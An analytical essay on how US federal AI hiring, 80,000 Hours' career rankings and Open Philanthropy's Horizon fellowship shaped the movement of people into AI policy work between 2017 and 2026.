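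Even 250 overstates the number of AI specialists. The official count covered "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, economists, product managers and recruiters, and agencies reported their own numbers. Many of the jobs also had little to do with AI governance as people in AI safety understand it. The surge's three aims were to build the capacity to make and enforce AI policy, to use AI in public services and to strengthen research. The Department of Homeland Security was using direct-hire authority to recruit an AI Corps of 50 for work that included air travel, border security and cyber defence. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force did not publish a breakdown of hires by aim, so its report does not show how many of the new staff worked on policy.

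In the same document, agencies said they needed more than 350 people beyond those they already planned to hire to meet current needs. This is the best official figure for their unmet demand. In a small survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, over half thought their organisations lacked the right positions to build, manage or buy AI. The president's budget proposed $20 million for AI and technology staff at the US Digital Service and $8 million for hiring at eleven agencies, but Congress had to approve the money.

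The task force also described the Intergovernmental Personnel Act as an excellent but "underutilized" way to bring in technical experts, and named philanthropists and foundations among those who could support fellowships leading to government careers. By April 2024, the federal government was openly inviting the kind of help Open Philanthropy had funded since 2022. The invitation came too late to have prompted that funding, though it may have encouraged more.

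### Cuts in 2025 and a different kind of hiring

Federal demand for AI staff fell in 2025 and recovered in 2026, but by then the government mostly wanted engineers to build and run its own systems. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had mandated the hiring surge, and froze most civilian hiring. The surge also lost one of its three channels that day, when he turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, whose staff later helped cut the federal workforce.

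The government lost more than 300,000 employees that year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). That total covers every occupation, and some of the people recruited during the surge stayed. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) describes a July 2026 graduation at which OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the government had "starved for talent". The fellowship lasts two years, so this record class must have started in 2024, during the surge, and its size is evidence of what the Biden administration wanted then.

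New recruitment began in December 2025 with the US Tech Force, which offers early-career technologists two-year posts at salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000. The Office of Personnel Management aimed to hire 1,000 of them by the end of March 2026 and announced nearly 30 companies as partners, including OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia.

Hiring was much slower than planned. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May, of whom 10 had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. That was half the target, more than seven months late, but still about twice as many people as the talent surge hired in its first year.

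The delay shows that agencies can be slow to hire even when qualified candidates are available. On 2 June, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies that 1,829 technology candidates had passed their assessments and were available to hire, about half of them through Tech Force. He urged agencies to use the pool before advertising similar jobs. He also listed possible causes of delay, including confirmation of funding, security checks and the capacity to take on new staff. An OPM spokesperson told FedScoop in November that agencies were "hungry for this talent". That may well have been true, but agencies cannot offer anyone a job until they have confirmed their funding.

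The Tech Force candidates in that pool were software engineers, data analysts and IT project managers. People like them can help an agency use AI, and a few may end up advising on policy, but the programme does not recruit for AI governance. Neither did most of the recruiting drives that followed. At the end of June the Pentagon started its own drive within Tech Force, which *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) described as an effort to bring in technical staff. In August, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that OPM also wanted at least a third of external hires across government to be early in their careers.

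Newhouse (2026) pointed out in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* that the Biden administration had also used Kupor's recruiting strategies. But the programme for senior technologists had shrunk. The General Services Administration (GSA) announced 17 Presidential Innovation Fellows for 2026, half the 34 it had planned to hire in 2024.

### The office that tests AI models

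For people who worry about catastrophic risks, the most relevant federal employer is a small division of the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

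The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The director it hired in April 2026 was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics saw this as a threat to the centre's independence, while others saw it as a possible route to more money.

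The government's ambitions for testing have meanwhile grown. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. That October, a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the arrangement worked like licensing in practice, because officials had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Judging a powerful new model in a month takes the kind of specialists that AI safety organisations train, but a centre with $10 million can employ a few dozen of them at most.

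Congress may change that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in late June the House science committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

Attention to AI, by contrast, was as high in late 2026 as it had been in 2023. On 5 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale predicted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI would top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees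 will also have to replace many of their staff because the majority is changing, so some offices will be looking for people who understand AI just as the hearings begin.

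## How 80,000 Hours ranked AI policy careers, 2017 to 2026

80,000 Hours ranked AI policy above technical safety research in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out. It put technical research first in March 2022 and policy first again in August 2024, so policy ranked second during the 2023 Senate hearings and the first months of the federal hiring surge. Comparing only the 2022 and 2024 rankings would make the return to policy look like a new enthusiasm.

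### Policy in first place, 2018 to 2021

The early argument for policy was that it mattered as much as technical research and attracted fewer people. Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2017, called policy "just as important" as technical work. Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought policy had become relatively more neglected because the number of technical researchers had grown so fast. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, while far more dealt with nearer-term problems such as driverless cars and drones.

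Brundage had three reasons for wanting people to start soon. Policies could take a long time to put in place. Some questions would be easier to settle while AI was less advanced and fewer people had fixed views or interests to defend. And nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, so sudden advances were possible. Only the last reason is about timelines, and it rests on uncertainty about them. Brundage said it was commonly thought that human-level AI was unlikely in the very near term, and a reader who agreed could still accept all three reasons.

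Government demand played an even smaller part. Brundage thought it was unclear where in government someone could best work on advanced AI. He advised people with research experience to study the open questions first, because there were few good proposals to promote.

In September 2018, 80,000 Hours announced a list of ten "priority paths", with "AI policy and strategy" first and technical safety research second. "Strategy" meant research on the largest policy questions, such as whether many actors or only a few should have advanced AI. The organisation warned that all ten paths were extremely competitive.

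In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published an article that focused on government jobs rather than research and urged Americans to build expertise in US AI policy. 80,000 Hours had talked to three senior government officials, three federal employees who worked on science and technology, three congressional staffers and various outside advisers. The article argued that the US government would probably help decide how people develop and use advanced AI. It said governments could encourage a race in which developers neglect safety, or prevent one, and a good outcome seemed more likely if more officials understood AI and cared about its long-term effects.

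The article estimated that there was room for hundreds of people on this path, but said that someone could spend a whole career on it and achieve little. 80,000 Hours hired Niel Bowerman as an in-house specialist on AI policy careers to help US citizens pursue the path.

This was more than two years before the National Security Commission on AI published its final report on the government's shortage of technical staff. The officials whom 80,000 Hours consulted may have described the same shortage privately, but the published argument did not depend on it. The article recommended jobs that "may one day" lead to work on the most relevant parts of AI policy, to prepare people for demand that 80,000 Hours expected.

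The organisation kept to this advice through 2019. Benjamin Todd, the chief executive at the time and the list's main author, discussed it in a podcast from that November, *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020). He said AI policy was "at the very top" and that the organisation had "doubled down" on it in the past year or so. He also said the paths were "not really ranked" and that readers paid too much attention to the order.

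Readers do not seem to have followed the ranking very closely. Government and policy had been in first place for more than a year, and 80,000 Hours had been "banging on about it", but Todd thought it might still be the path readers most neglected among the five broad types of career the organisation recommended. The ranking does influence careers, but its effect may be modest unless there are also jobs or fellowships to apply for.

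A belief that policy was important and short of people is enough to explain why 80,000 Hours originally ranked it first. Neither of the two explanations for the turn to policy is needed, since the large published forecast updates came in 2022 or later and federal agencies were not yet recruiting AI specialists in a coordinated way.

### Technical research moves ahead in March 2022

Todd announced the reversal in a Twitter thread, *Which career paths are highest-impact?*, dated 25 March 2022 in *Benjamin Todd*, upcarta's index of his writing. The only reason he gave was that demand for engineers in technical AI safety seemed to have risen significantly over the previous few years. He described the new order as one of the main changes "since last year", so policy had presumably stayed first into 2021. Todd was still chief executive of 80,000 Hours at the time, and was replaced two months later.

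According to the thread, the organisation chose the most pressing world problems, identified the main bottlenecks to progress on each, and looked for careers that could relieve those bottlenecks and that at least 30 people could follow. It then ranked the careers by impact, assuming a person would be equally well suited to all of them. Todd called the result "sketchy" and said that in practice a person's fit for the work usually matters more.

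A ranking made this way can change because jobs fill up or open, even if nobody has changed their mind about what matters. For example, operations management, the work of running an organisation's finances, hiring and offices, was fifth in 2018. By late 2019 it had slipped, partly because readers had taken many of the vacant jobs, and it later dropped off the list. Todd put it back in March 2022 because new organisations were growing quickly and needed such staff again. Wiblin and colleagues had noticed that a career may stop being urgent because people read that it is urgent.

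Technical safety research appears to have moved into first place for a similar reason: employers wanted more engineers. Todd did not say that policy had become less important or less neglected, and technical research rose even though it was clearly the larger field. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, the organisation's 2022 profile of the problem, estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the risk, about two-thirds of them on technical research and the rest on policy research and advocacy. These figures are rough, since the organisation's guide to technical research gives about 300 for technical researchers alone.

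Todd does not mention timelines in the thread. He comes closest when he says that the most powerful AI systems might well be built in China at some point "over the next 50 years", which suggests he did not expect them within ten. He may have held shorter timelines privately, but he posted the thread a few weeks before the first big drop in the Metaculus forecasts, so the change to the ranking cannot have been a response to that drop.

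Technical research then stayed first for more than two years. 80,000 Hours had more influence in this period than before, with its one-to-one advisers holding three times as many calls in 2022 as in 2020. Anyone who moved into policy in 2022 or 2023 because of the ranking was following advice that placed technical research higher.

80,000 Hours continued to recommend policy careers. In its 2023 career review, it said that AI governance could be many people's highest-impact option, but it also gave reasons for caution. There were few concrete proposals that a government could adopt, and several experts warned that much governance research might prove useless. 80,000 Hours also knew of few openings in advocacy or in external auditing of AI companies.

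That July, 80,000 Hours updated its guide to working in US AI policy but did not change its ranking. In April 2024 its website menu still listed technical research first and governance second, about a year after the burst of forecast updates that followed ChatGPT and almost six months after President Biden's executive order.

### The nine reasons for the August 2024 change

At the end of August 2024, 80,000 Hours told its newsletter readers that AI governance and policy had swapped places with technical research in its career ranking, and gave nine reasons. They appear below grouped by type rather than in their original order, with a note on whether 80,000 Hours was describing a recent change, since a long-standing condition could support the new ranking but not explain why it changed in 2024.

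| Type of reason | What 80,000 Hours said | Recent change? |
|---|---|---|
| Open roles and government readiness | Governance jobs had increased especially fast, and governments looked readier to act | Yes |
| Open roles and government readiness | Policy posts inside key AI organisations could clearly affect how the technology develops | Yes |
| Maturity of technical governance | Many experts were increasingly excited about using technical skill to shape policy | Yes |
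| Maturity of technical governance | Many people with technical track records were choosing governance | Yes |
| Neglectedness | Governance was still a less developed field than technical safety research | No |
| Industry opposition | Industry was clearly resisting policies meant to reduce risk | Yes |
| Breadth of risks | Governance also addresses misuse, lasting totalitarianism and the possible suffering of digital minds | No |
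| Breadth of risks | Even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make developers use it consistently | Partly |
| Pace of AI progress | Faster progress and fiercer competition might call for decisions that buy time for safety research | Yes |

The first reason in the table is the only one that includes both more jobs and readier governments, and it best supports the demand explanation. The same newsletter cited a "surprising amount" of recent action, including international summits, the export controls on AI hardware, Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, all of which came before the ranking changed.

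The increase in jobs is weaker evidence of government demand than it first appears, because 80,000 Hours did not say who was paying for them. If most were at think tanks and nonprofits backed by AI safety funders, the increase shows that the field was growing but is little evidence of what governments wanted. A government that is ready to act on AI may also have no budget to hire anyone, as happened in parts of the federal hiring surge. The other reason of this type concerns policy posts inside key AI organisations, which reflect companies' need for policy staff rather than government demand.

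Two of the nine reasons concern technical governance. Since its cautious review of 2023, 80,000 Hours had become able to list several approaches under active debate. One would require a "safety case", a structured argument that a model is safe, before a company deploys it. Others would set security standards for AI companies or settle who is liable when AI causes harm. People with technical skills now had definite policy work to do, which they had mostly lacked when governance meant, in the organisation's words, "researching nascent ideas".

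This suggests that governance had become a better use of technical talent because the field itself had developed, an explanation separate from both timelines and demand. That development also slightly weakens the argument from neglectedness, since each new proposal develops the field further. Neglectedness could not explain the change anyway, because Brundage had used the same argument in 2017 and it was still true in 2022, when policy moved down the ranking.

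Industry opposition probably adds to the demand for policy workers, because it creates work for people who can defend a bill, although 80,000 Hours did not make the connection. The opposition arises because governments have started to act, since companies have little reason to fight AI policies until legislators propose some. California's legislature had passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, the same week as the announcement, and the newsletter promoted an interview with one of the bill's supporters about the objections to it.

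The reason about pace is the closest to the timelines explanation, and it links faster progress to policy in particular, as that explanation requires. But 80,000 Hours did not say that it expected advanced AI sooner than before. None of the nine reasons includes an arrival date, a forecast or any mention of a changed forecast. Accelerating progress is also compatible with an unchanged timeline, because someone who had always expected progress to speed up in the 2020s would have had no reason to change their forecast in 2024.

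### How far the reasons reveal the motive

Only one of the nine reasons is about the pace of AI, but that count proves little because 80,000 Hours gave the reasons no weights, and any one could have mattered more than the other eight together. The reasons also appeared in a newsletter meant to persuade. The organisation said it was excited to encourage more people into governance and linked to a post in which Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, described the governance talent it wanted to see.

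The organisation's ranking method adds to the difficulty. Arden Koehler, the website's director, described it in a reply to the EA Forum post *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. She surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the question with colleagues, and then decided how to combine the answers, without a vote or formula. The organisation does not publish the surveys. It once published numerical scores for something like its list of world problems, but stopped because the calculations weren't driving its views.

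If Koehler used the same process in 2024, the nine reasons explain a ranking that came largely from private opinions. For example, if ten advisers had moved policy up because they now expected AGI by 2030, but had told her only their new rankings, she could have written an honest list of reasons that never mentioned timelines. Koehler also started from the previous list and adjusted it, which would tend to delay any change, so the advisers' opinions could have shifted well before August 2024.

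Some evidence suggests that staff at 80,000 Hours were more concerned about short timelines than its publications showed. When the organisation announced its focus on AGI in 2025, it thanked people in effective altruism for asking whether its earlier plans were consistent with its beliefs about timelines. In the discussion afterwards, someone replying on its behalf conceded that the website did not fully reflect the urgency that staff thought was warranted. The lack of any mention of timelines in August 2024 is therefore only weak evidence that they played no part.

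But the newsletter may have left out shorter timelines only because they make both policy and technical research more urgent. It was explaining why policy should rank higher, and a writer making that comparison would naturally mention what distinguishes the two, such as the number of vacancies or the state of the field.

The best evidence of motive is that 80,000 Hours' rankings repeatedly followed demand from employers. In 2022 Todd moved technical research up because employers wanted more safety engineers, and in 2024 the organisation moved policy up partly because governance jobs had multiplied. Operations management also rose and fell with its vacancies. A ranking based on bottlenecks should change in this way, and the pattern makes the claim about jobs more credible than if it had appeared only once, in a newsletter that had to justify the change. It supports demand as the cause of the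 2024 change, though this was demand from employers in general, not just the US government.

### What stayed the same in 2024

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and both careers were already at the top of its list before the swap. The change could redirect people who had decided to work on AI risk, but it gave nobody a new reason to care about AI rather than another problem, such as pandemics.

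Technical research moved down by one place, but 80,000 Hours still said it would "easily be many people's best option" if they were suited to it. On its careers page in September 2025, it warned that the best jobs in a lower-ranked path would often be better than most of the jobs in a higher one. With gaps that small, a modest change in the number of good vacancies could reverse the order of two neighbouring paths.

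The change restored the 2018 order, with policy ahead of technical research. Policy had ranked first for about three and a half years before Todd moved it to second, where it stayed for 29 months. Over the whole period, 80,000 Hours favoured policy before it favoured technical research, and for longer.

The work described as AI policy had changed more than its ranking. Brundage's guide mainly directed capable researchers towards unanswered questions about how advanced AI might affect the world. By 2024, "AI governance and policy" included writing standards, designing tests for dangerous abilities and enforcing controls on chips. The change was one of degree, since the 2019 article had already pointed Americans towards government jobs. Still, a reader who followed the top recommendation in 2024 was much more likely to find a job dealing with laws than one who followed it in 2018, who might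 well have become a researcher at Oxford.

### The focus on AGI in 2025

Timelines became an explicit reason for a change at 80,000 Hours in spring 2025, when the organisation decided to put its proactive effort into helping the world through the transition to AGI. Its first reason was that AGI by 2030 was plausible, "much sooner than most of us would have predicted 5 years ago". It also thought that there was limited time to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed, and that it was well placed to help more people do so.

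The second of these reasons combines timelines with government readiness. A window of opportunity closes when AGI arrives or when legislators settle the rules, which they could do early or late regardless of how the technology develops. Even so, the emphasis on dates was new. *EA Organization Updates* (2025), a monthly digest, records that 80,000 Hours also published a post around this time on when experts expect AGI.

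80,000 Hours put AI ahead of other problems. It stopped planning new articles on subjects unconnected with AGI and raised the standard for non-AI vacancies on its job board, but kept its old material online. One critic on the EA Forum objected that short timelines were a poor reason to neglect everything else. She argued that if transformative AI were five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics would need to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast. The organisation agreed that such work mattered and said it would still cover subjects like biosecurity where they affected how the arrival of AGI would go.

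The new strategy did not change the order of the two AI careers. The careers page still listed governance first and technical research second that September, and the 80,000 Hours menu had them in the same order in June 2026. Policy was already first, so the unchanged order is not evidence that shorter timelines do nothing for policy. But 80,000 Hours accepted a timeline of about five years without concluding that government was too slow to be worth entering, which is the obvious objection to the timelines explanation.

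The decision also shows that when the organisation regards a changed timeline as decisive, it says so openly. It did this at the top of the announcement, where it was choosing between AI and other problems. In August 2024, it discussed jobs, governments and the state of the field when choosing between two ways of working on AI.

### The bottlenecks of 2026

By 2026, 80,000 Hours had largely stopped publishing a ranked list. Its *Top career paths* describes more than 20 careers and marks six of them as a "key bottleneck". The marked careers come first. Within the marked and unmarked groups, careers that already have a guide come before those whose guides are still to be written, and each set is in alphabetical order, so only the mark indicates a career's importance.

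The six with the mark are technical governance, US electoral politics, building up the AI safety field, grantmaking, biosecurity, and helping organisations grow. Technical safety research, AI policy jobs in the US government, congressional staffing, research on AI policy and strategy, and AI safety advocacy do not have it.

80,000 Hours now divides policy into separate careers and rates them differently, so its ratings no longer show whether policy as a whole ranks above technical research. It says the field badly needs people who understand compute and model testing, and that it needs people in election campaigns, but it says nothing similar about jobs in federal agencies. In January 2019, its main message to Americans was to build careers that could lead into government.

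*Top career paths* gives very little reasoning. It says only that technical governance work bridges "technical expertise and policy impact", and it promises a full guide later. For electoral politics, the reason given is that "who holds office affects everything". Neither line mentions timelines or vacancies, though a bottleneck is by definition a place where more people would help. The unmarked careers also get a single line, with no explanation of why they lack the mark.

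The mark for technical governance continues the argument of August 2024, when two of the nine reasons were about that kind of work. Electoral politics is harder to connect with the earlier advice. None of the nine reasons mentioned elections, although the one about industry opposition implied that well-designed policies would also need political support.

The missing mark for government jobs fits the hiring record of 2025 and 2026, when federal agencies cut staff and then recruited mainly engineers to build and run their own systems. A career adviser looking at those vacancies might reasonably have sent fewer people interested in AI risk towards them. But the missing mark could equally mean that enough good candidates were already applying, as had once happened with operations management. *Top career paths* doesn't show whether 80,000 Hours thought Washington had too few suitable jobs or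 already had enough suitable applicants.

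## Fellowships built with AI safety money

Open Philanthropy advertised its first policy fellowship in July 2021, sixteen months before ChatGPT came out and about nine months before the Metaculus forecasts first dropped sharply. The programme became the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that had placed more than 80 people in Washington by January 2026. 80,000 Hours ranked AI policy above technical research from 2018 until March 2022, but technically trained readers who wanted to follow that advice had few programmes to apply to.

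### A hiring problem at Georgetown

Remco Zwetsloot had the idea while working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had a doctorate in political science and had spent a few months at OpenAI as a contractor. At CSET he ran a team that studied the AI workforce, and in 2019 he also helped recruit CSET's own staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI than to take a risk on technical people who had never worked in policy. He tried to help the technical candidates find another way into policy, but knew of few programmes that would train them.

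The shortage Zwetsloot describes was at CSET, a think tank, and Open Philanthropy was paying for nearly all of its work. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's October 2023 investigation, reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy therefore funded both the employer with the hiring problem and the programme meant to solve it. Government offices probably had similar trouble, since the National Security Commission on AI described a talent deficit there in March 2021. But Zwetsloot's experience at CSET does not show that any agency had a vacancy it could not fill.

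Open Philanthropy knew Zwetsloot through CSET and agreed to back a fellowship as a trial. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity to receive grants, so he and his colleagues ran the programme as consultants to the foundation.

### The first call for applicants

Open Philanthropy announced the fellowship in an EA Forum post, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!*, which was online by 23 July 2021, when an AI safety newsletter linked to it. Applications closed on 15 September, and the foundation expected placements to begin in early or mid-2022. It wanted more people to work on US policy in the areas covered by its longtermist grantmaking, especially AI and biosecurity. Longtermism is the view that people today should give great weight to how their actions affect the distant future.

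Open Philanthropy wrote on the fellowship's page that AI and biotechnology could profoundly change society and that US policy would affect how they developed. It also considered fellowships a proven way for people to find out whether policy work suited them. These reasons could also have applied in 2018, because they do not depend on when advanced AI might arrive or on any recent request from officials.

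At the time, the public Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was moving later. Inside the foundation, Ajeya Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at roughly 15%. That is reason enough to start training policy advisers, so beliefs about AI surely mattered, but there is no sign that those beliefs had recently changed.

The design also suited a funder that thought it had time. Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who were unsure about policy work, and it took recent graduates as junior fellows at think tanks. It accepted that some fellows would find that government did not suit them and leave for technology companies or effective altruist organisations. It hoped that people would move between employers every few years and so learn to "translate" between technical experts and policymakers. A funder that expected decisive AI systems within five years would probably have looked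 for senior people who could start immediately.

The demand explanation fits the evidence a little better. The commission's final report had come out four months before the call, about enough time to design an application round. But the call does not mention the commission, and Zwetsloot's account of the problem is two years older. The fellowship looks most like a response to a long-standing shortage, by a funder that expected government to matter more later.

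### Fifteen fellows in the summer of 2022

*Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, dates the funding for the first cohort to January 2022. The $2,869,940 for 15 fellows, or about $191,000 each, covered grants to the fellows, some of the programme's running costs, and grants to some host organisations. Those hosts were paid to take a fellow, so their willingness to do so is even weaker evidence of demand than if they had only received a free worker.

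The fellows started that summer. Open Philanthropy published their biographies, which show how few of them worked on AI inside government:

| Type of host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and similar nonprofits | 7 | 3 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 |

Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and supported the Senate AI Caucus. Julia Pan went to a Senate Commerce subcommittee, and Lisa Einstein went to the government's cybersecurity agency. One of the think tank fellows went to CSET, where Zwetsloot had first noticed the problem.

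A second call, *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022), was online by 9 August 2022. The foundation said it was repeating the programme because of the first cohort's success. Those fellows had only just started work, so "success" can only have meant that the programme had found good people and hosts had accepted them.

Cotra published her shorter timeline on 2 August, and the call for applications to the second round appeared no later than a week after that. Planning for the round must have begun earlier. Her colleagues may have known by then that her views were changing, and this is the only point in the fellowship's early history when a private forecast update could have played a part. ChatGPT could not have influenced the decision to hold the round, because applications closed on 15 September, more than two months before its release.

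### Independence and the money behind it

Zwetsloot and his colleagues set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and took over the fellowship. He became executive director and Joan Gass became managing director, and they were its only employees that year. Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax returns, gives the organisation's finances for its first three years.

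| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.7 million |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million |
| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | $19.9 million |

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on donors' tax returns, lists Horizon's largest early grant, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, under 2023, but Good Ventures must have paid it by the end of 2022. Grantable also lists $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund under 2022. The two grants add up to $11,937,990, exactly what Horizon reported receiving in 2022, and Horizon had nearly all of it in cash on 31 December of that year.

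ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. A foundation could in principle conceive, approve and pay a grant as large as Horizon's within a month, but it is much more likely that the decision came before the release. The grant was also big enough to cover everything Horizon spent up to the end of 2024, so the organisation that journalists discovered in the autumn of 2023 could have run its programme at that scale even if Congress had never held a hearing on AI.

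The funders are harder to identify after 2022. About 58% of the $30.1 million that Grantable records went through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which pass on money from donors who can remain anonymous. Good Ventures and the Action Fund gave about 40%. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

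### Cohort sizes from 2022 to 2027

Horizon's own figures cover most of the cohorts. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a 2023 EA Forum post, quotes Horizon as having had 15 fellows in its first round and 20 in its second. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) records 27 for 2025, which Horizon called its largest cohort yet. Horizon's January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, gives 35 for 2026.

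The 2024 cohort had an estimated 23 to 26 fellows. By mid-2025 Horizon counted at least 85 fellows and alumni, and the 2022, 2023 and 2025 cohorts account for 62 of them, which leaves at least 23. The upper limit is 26 because the 2025 cohort was the largest so far. The estimate assumes that Horizon included the 2025 fellows, counted everyone once and left out people from its other programmes. The total in the January advertisement is less precise, at more than 80 placed, and would allow a 2024 cohort as small as 19.

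| Cohort | Applications closed | Fellows | Change from previous cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15 September 2021 | 15 | |
| 2023 | 15 September 2022 | 20 | +5 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 23 to 26 (estimate) | +3 to +6 |
| 2025 | 30 August 2024 | 27 | +1 to +4 |
| 2026 | 28 August 2025 | 35 | +8 |

Growth was steady, and the excitement of 2023 had little visible effect on it. The 2024 cohort was the first whose members applied after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Sam Altman's Senate testimony, yet it was at most six people larger than the one before. The change in the 80,000 Hours ranking cannot explain much of the 2025 cohort either. Applications closed on 30 August 2024, according to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?* (2024), a later post with the same title as the one from 2023. That was within days of the announcement that policy had moved back into first place.

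The biggest increase came in the 2026 cohort, and it fits neither explanation well. Horizon chose those fellows in the second half of 2025, when the government was shedding employees and President Trump had revoked the order behind the federal hiring surge. That year, the forecast for the stronger Metaculus question was also moving to a later date. Horizon's capacity seems to have mattered more than events in Washington or in the AI companies.

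The size of the 2027 cohort is not yet known. According to the notice Binghamton University circulated, applications closed on 30 August 2026 and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

### What limited the cohorts

Applicants do not seem to have been scarce, at least recently. Horizon reports that applications more than tripled in 2025. If that refers to the round that opened in the middle of the year, applications grew by over 200% while the cohort grew by 30%, or eight people. Some of the extra applicants may have been leaving federal jobs, and others may have been following 80,000 Hours, which had shifted its focus to AGI that spring. Not all of them were suitable, but they probably included more than eight people worth placing.

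Horizon's tax returns do not suggest that a lack of donations kept its cohorts small either. Its income tripled in 2024 while its spending rose by 24%, and it ended the year with enough to pay for almost four more years at the same rate. Some of that reserve was presumably set aside for the salaries of fellows it had already chosen. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for the donors it advises, nevertheless describes the work as "highly scalable" and argues that more funding would allow the fellowship to expand.

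The number of willing hosts is harder to judge because Horizon does not publish how many offices ask for a fellow, but indirect evidence suggests there were more than enough. Every fellow in the early rounds found a place, and most fellows receive several offers, according to the 2027 notice. That notice gives the matching rate as "nearly 100%", whereas the advertisement six months earlier gave it as 100%. One or two fellows in the enlarged 2026 cohort may not have found a host, but the change could also be cautious wording.

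In its January 2026 job advertisement, the Horizon Institute for Public Service called staff capacity "the biggest bottleneck" to further expansion. An employer trying to fill a post has a reason to say so, but Open Philanthropy raised the same concern in 2021, when it had no post to advertise. When someone asked in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum, whether the fellowship would continue, the foundation said it was unsure about the supply of good applicants and especially about finding staff and contractors for such time-intensive work. It said a shortage of people to run the programme would be the most likely reason for not repeating it.

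An organisation that can select, train and place 20 fellows well cannot do the same for 60 the next year, even if a chatbot has drawn public attention to AI. Cohort size is therefore a poor measure of demand for fellows, and the slow growth in 2023 and 2024 does not show that demand or urgency was weak.

Horizon's newer programmes reach more people with less work per participant. The Career Accelerator, which began in 2025, offers part-time remote mentoring and training, help with applications, and career development grants of up to $100,000. Its two pilot cohorts served more than 60 people, and Horizon planned to expand it to 100–150 or more a year.

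In 2026 Horizon also began to recruit people who could be useful immediately. It added a senior level to the 2027 fellowship, which pays $190,000 or more a year and is typically for people with at least twelve years' experience. A separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, with applications due on 22 July, was for people with government or policy experience who wanted to start in an executive branch office as soon as possible. The timelines explanation predicts quick routes for experienced people. But the rapid programme places people only in the executive branch, which had just taken on the job of examining leading AI models before their release, so the branch's demand for staff could also explain the programme.

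### Politico's charge and the replies

In October 2023 Politico reported that Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows were at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs showed at least two fellows at the closed AI Insight Forum that September.

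Critics thought a donor worried about human extinction was using these advisers to turn Congress towards distant risks. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest, since fellows might help write laws that affected their backers.

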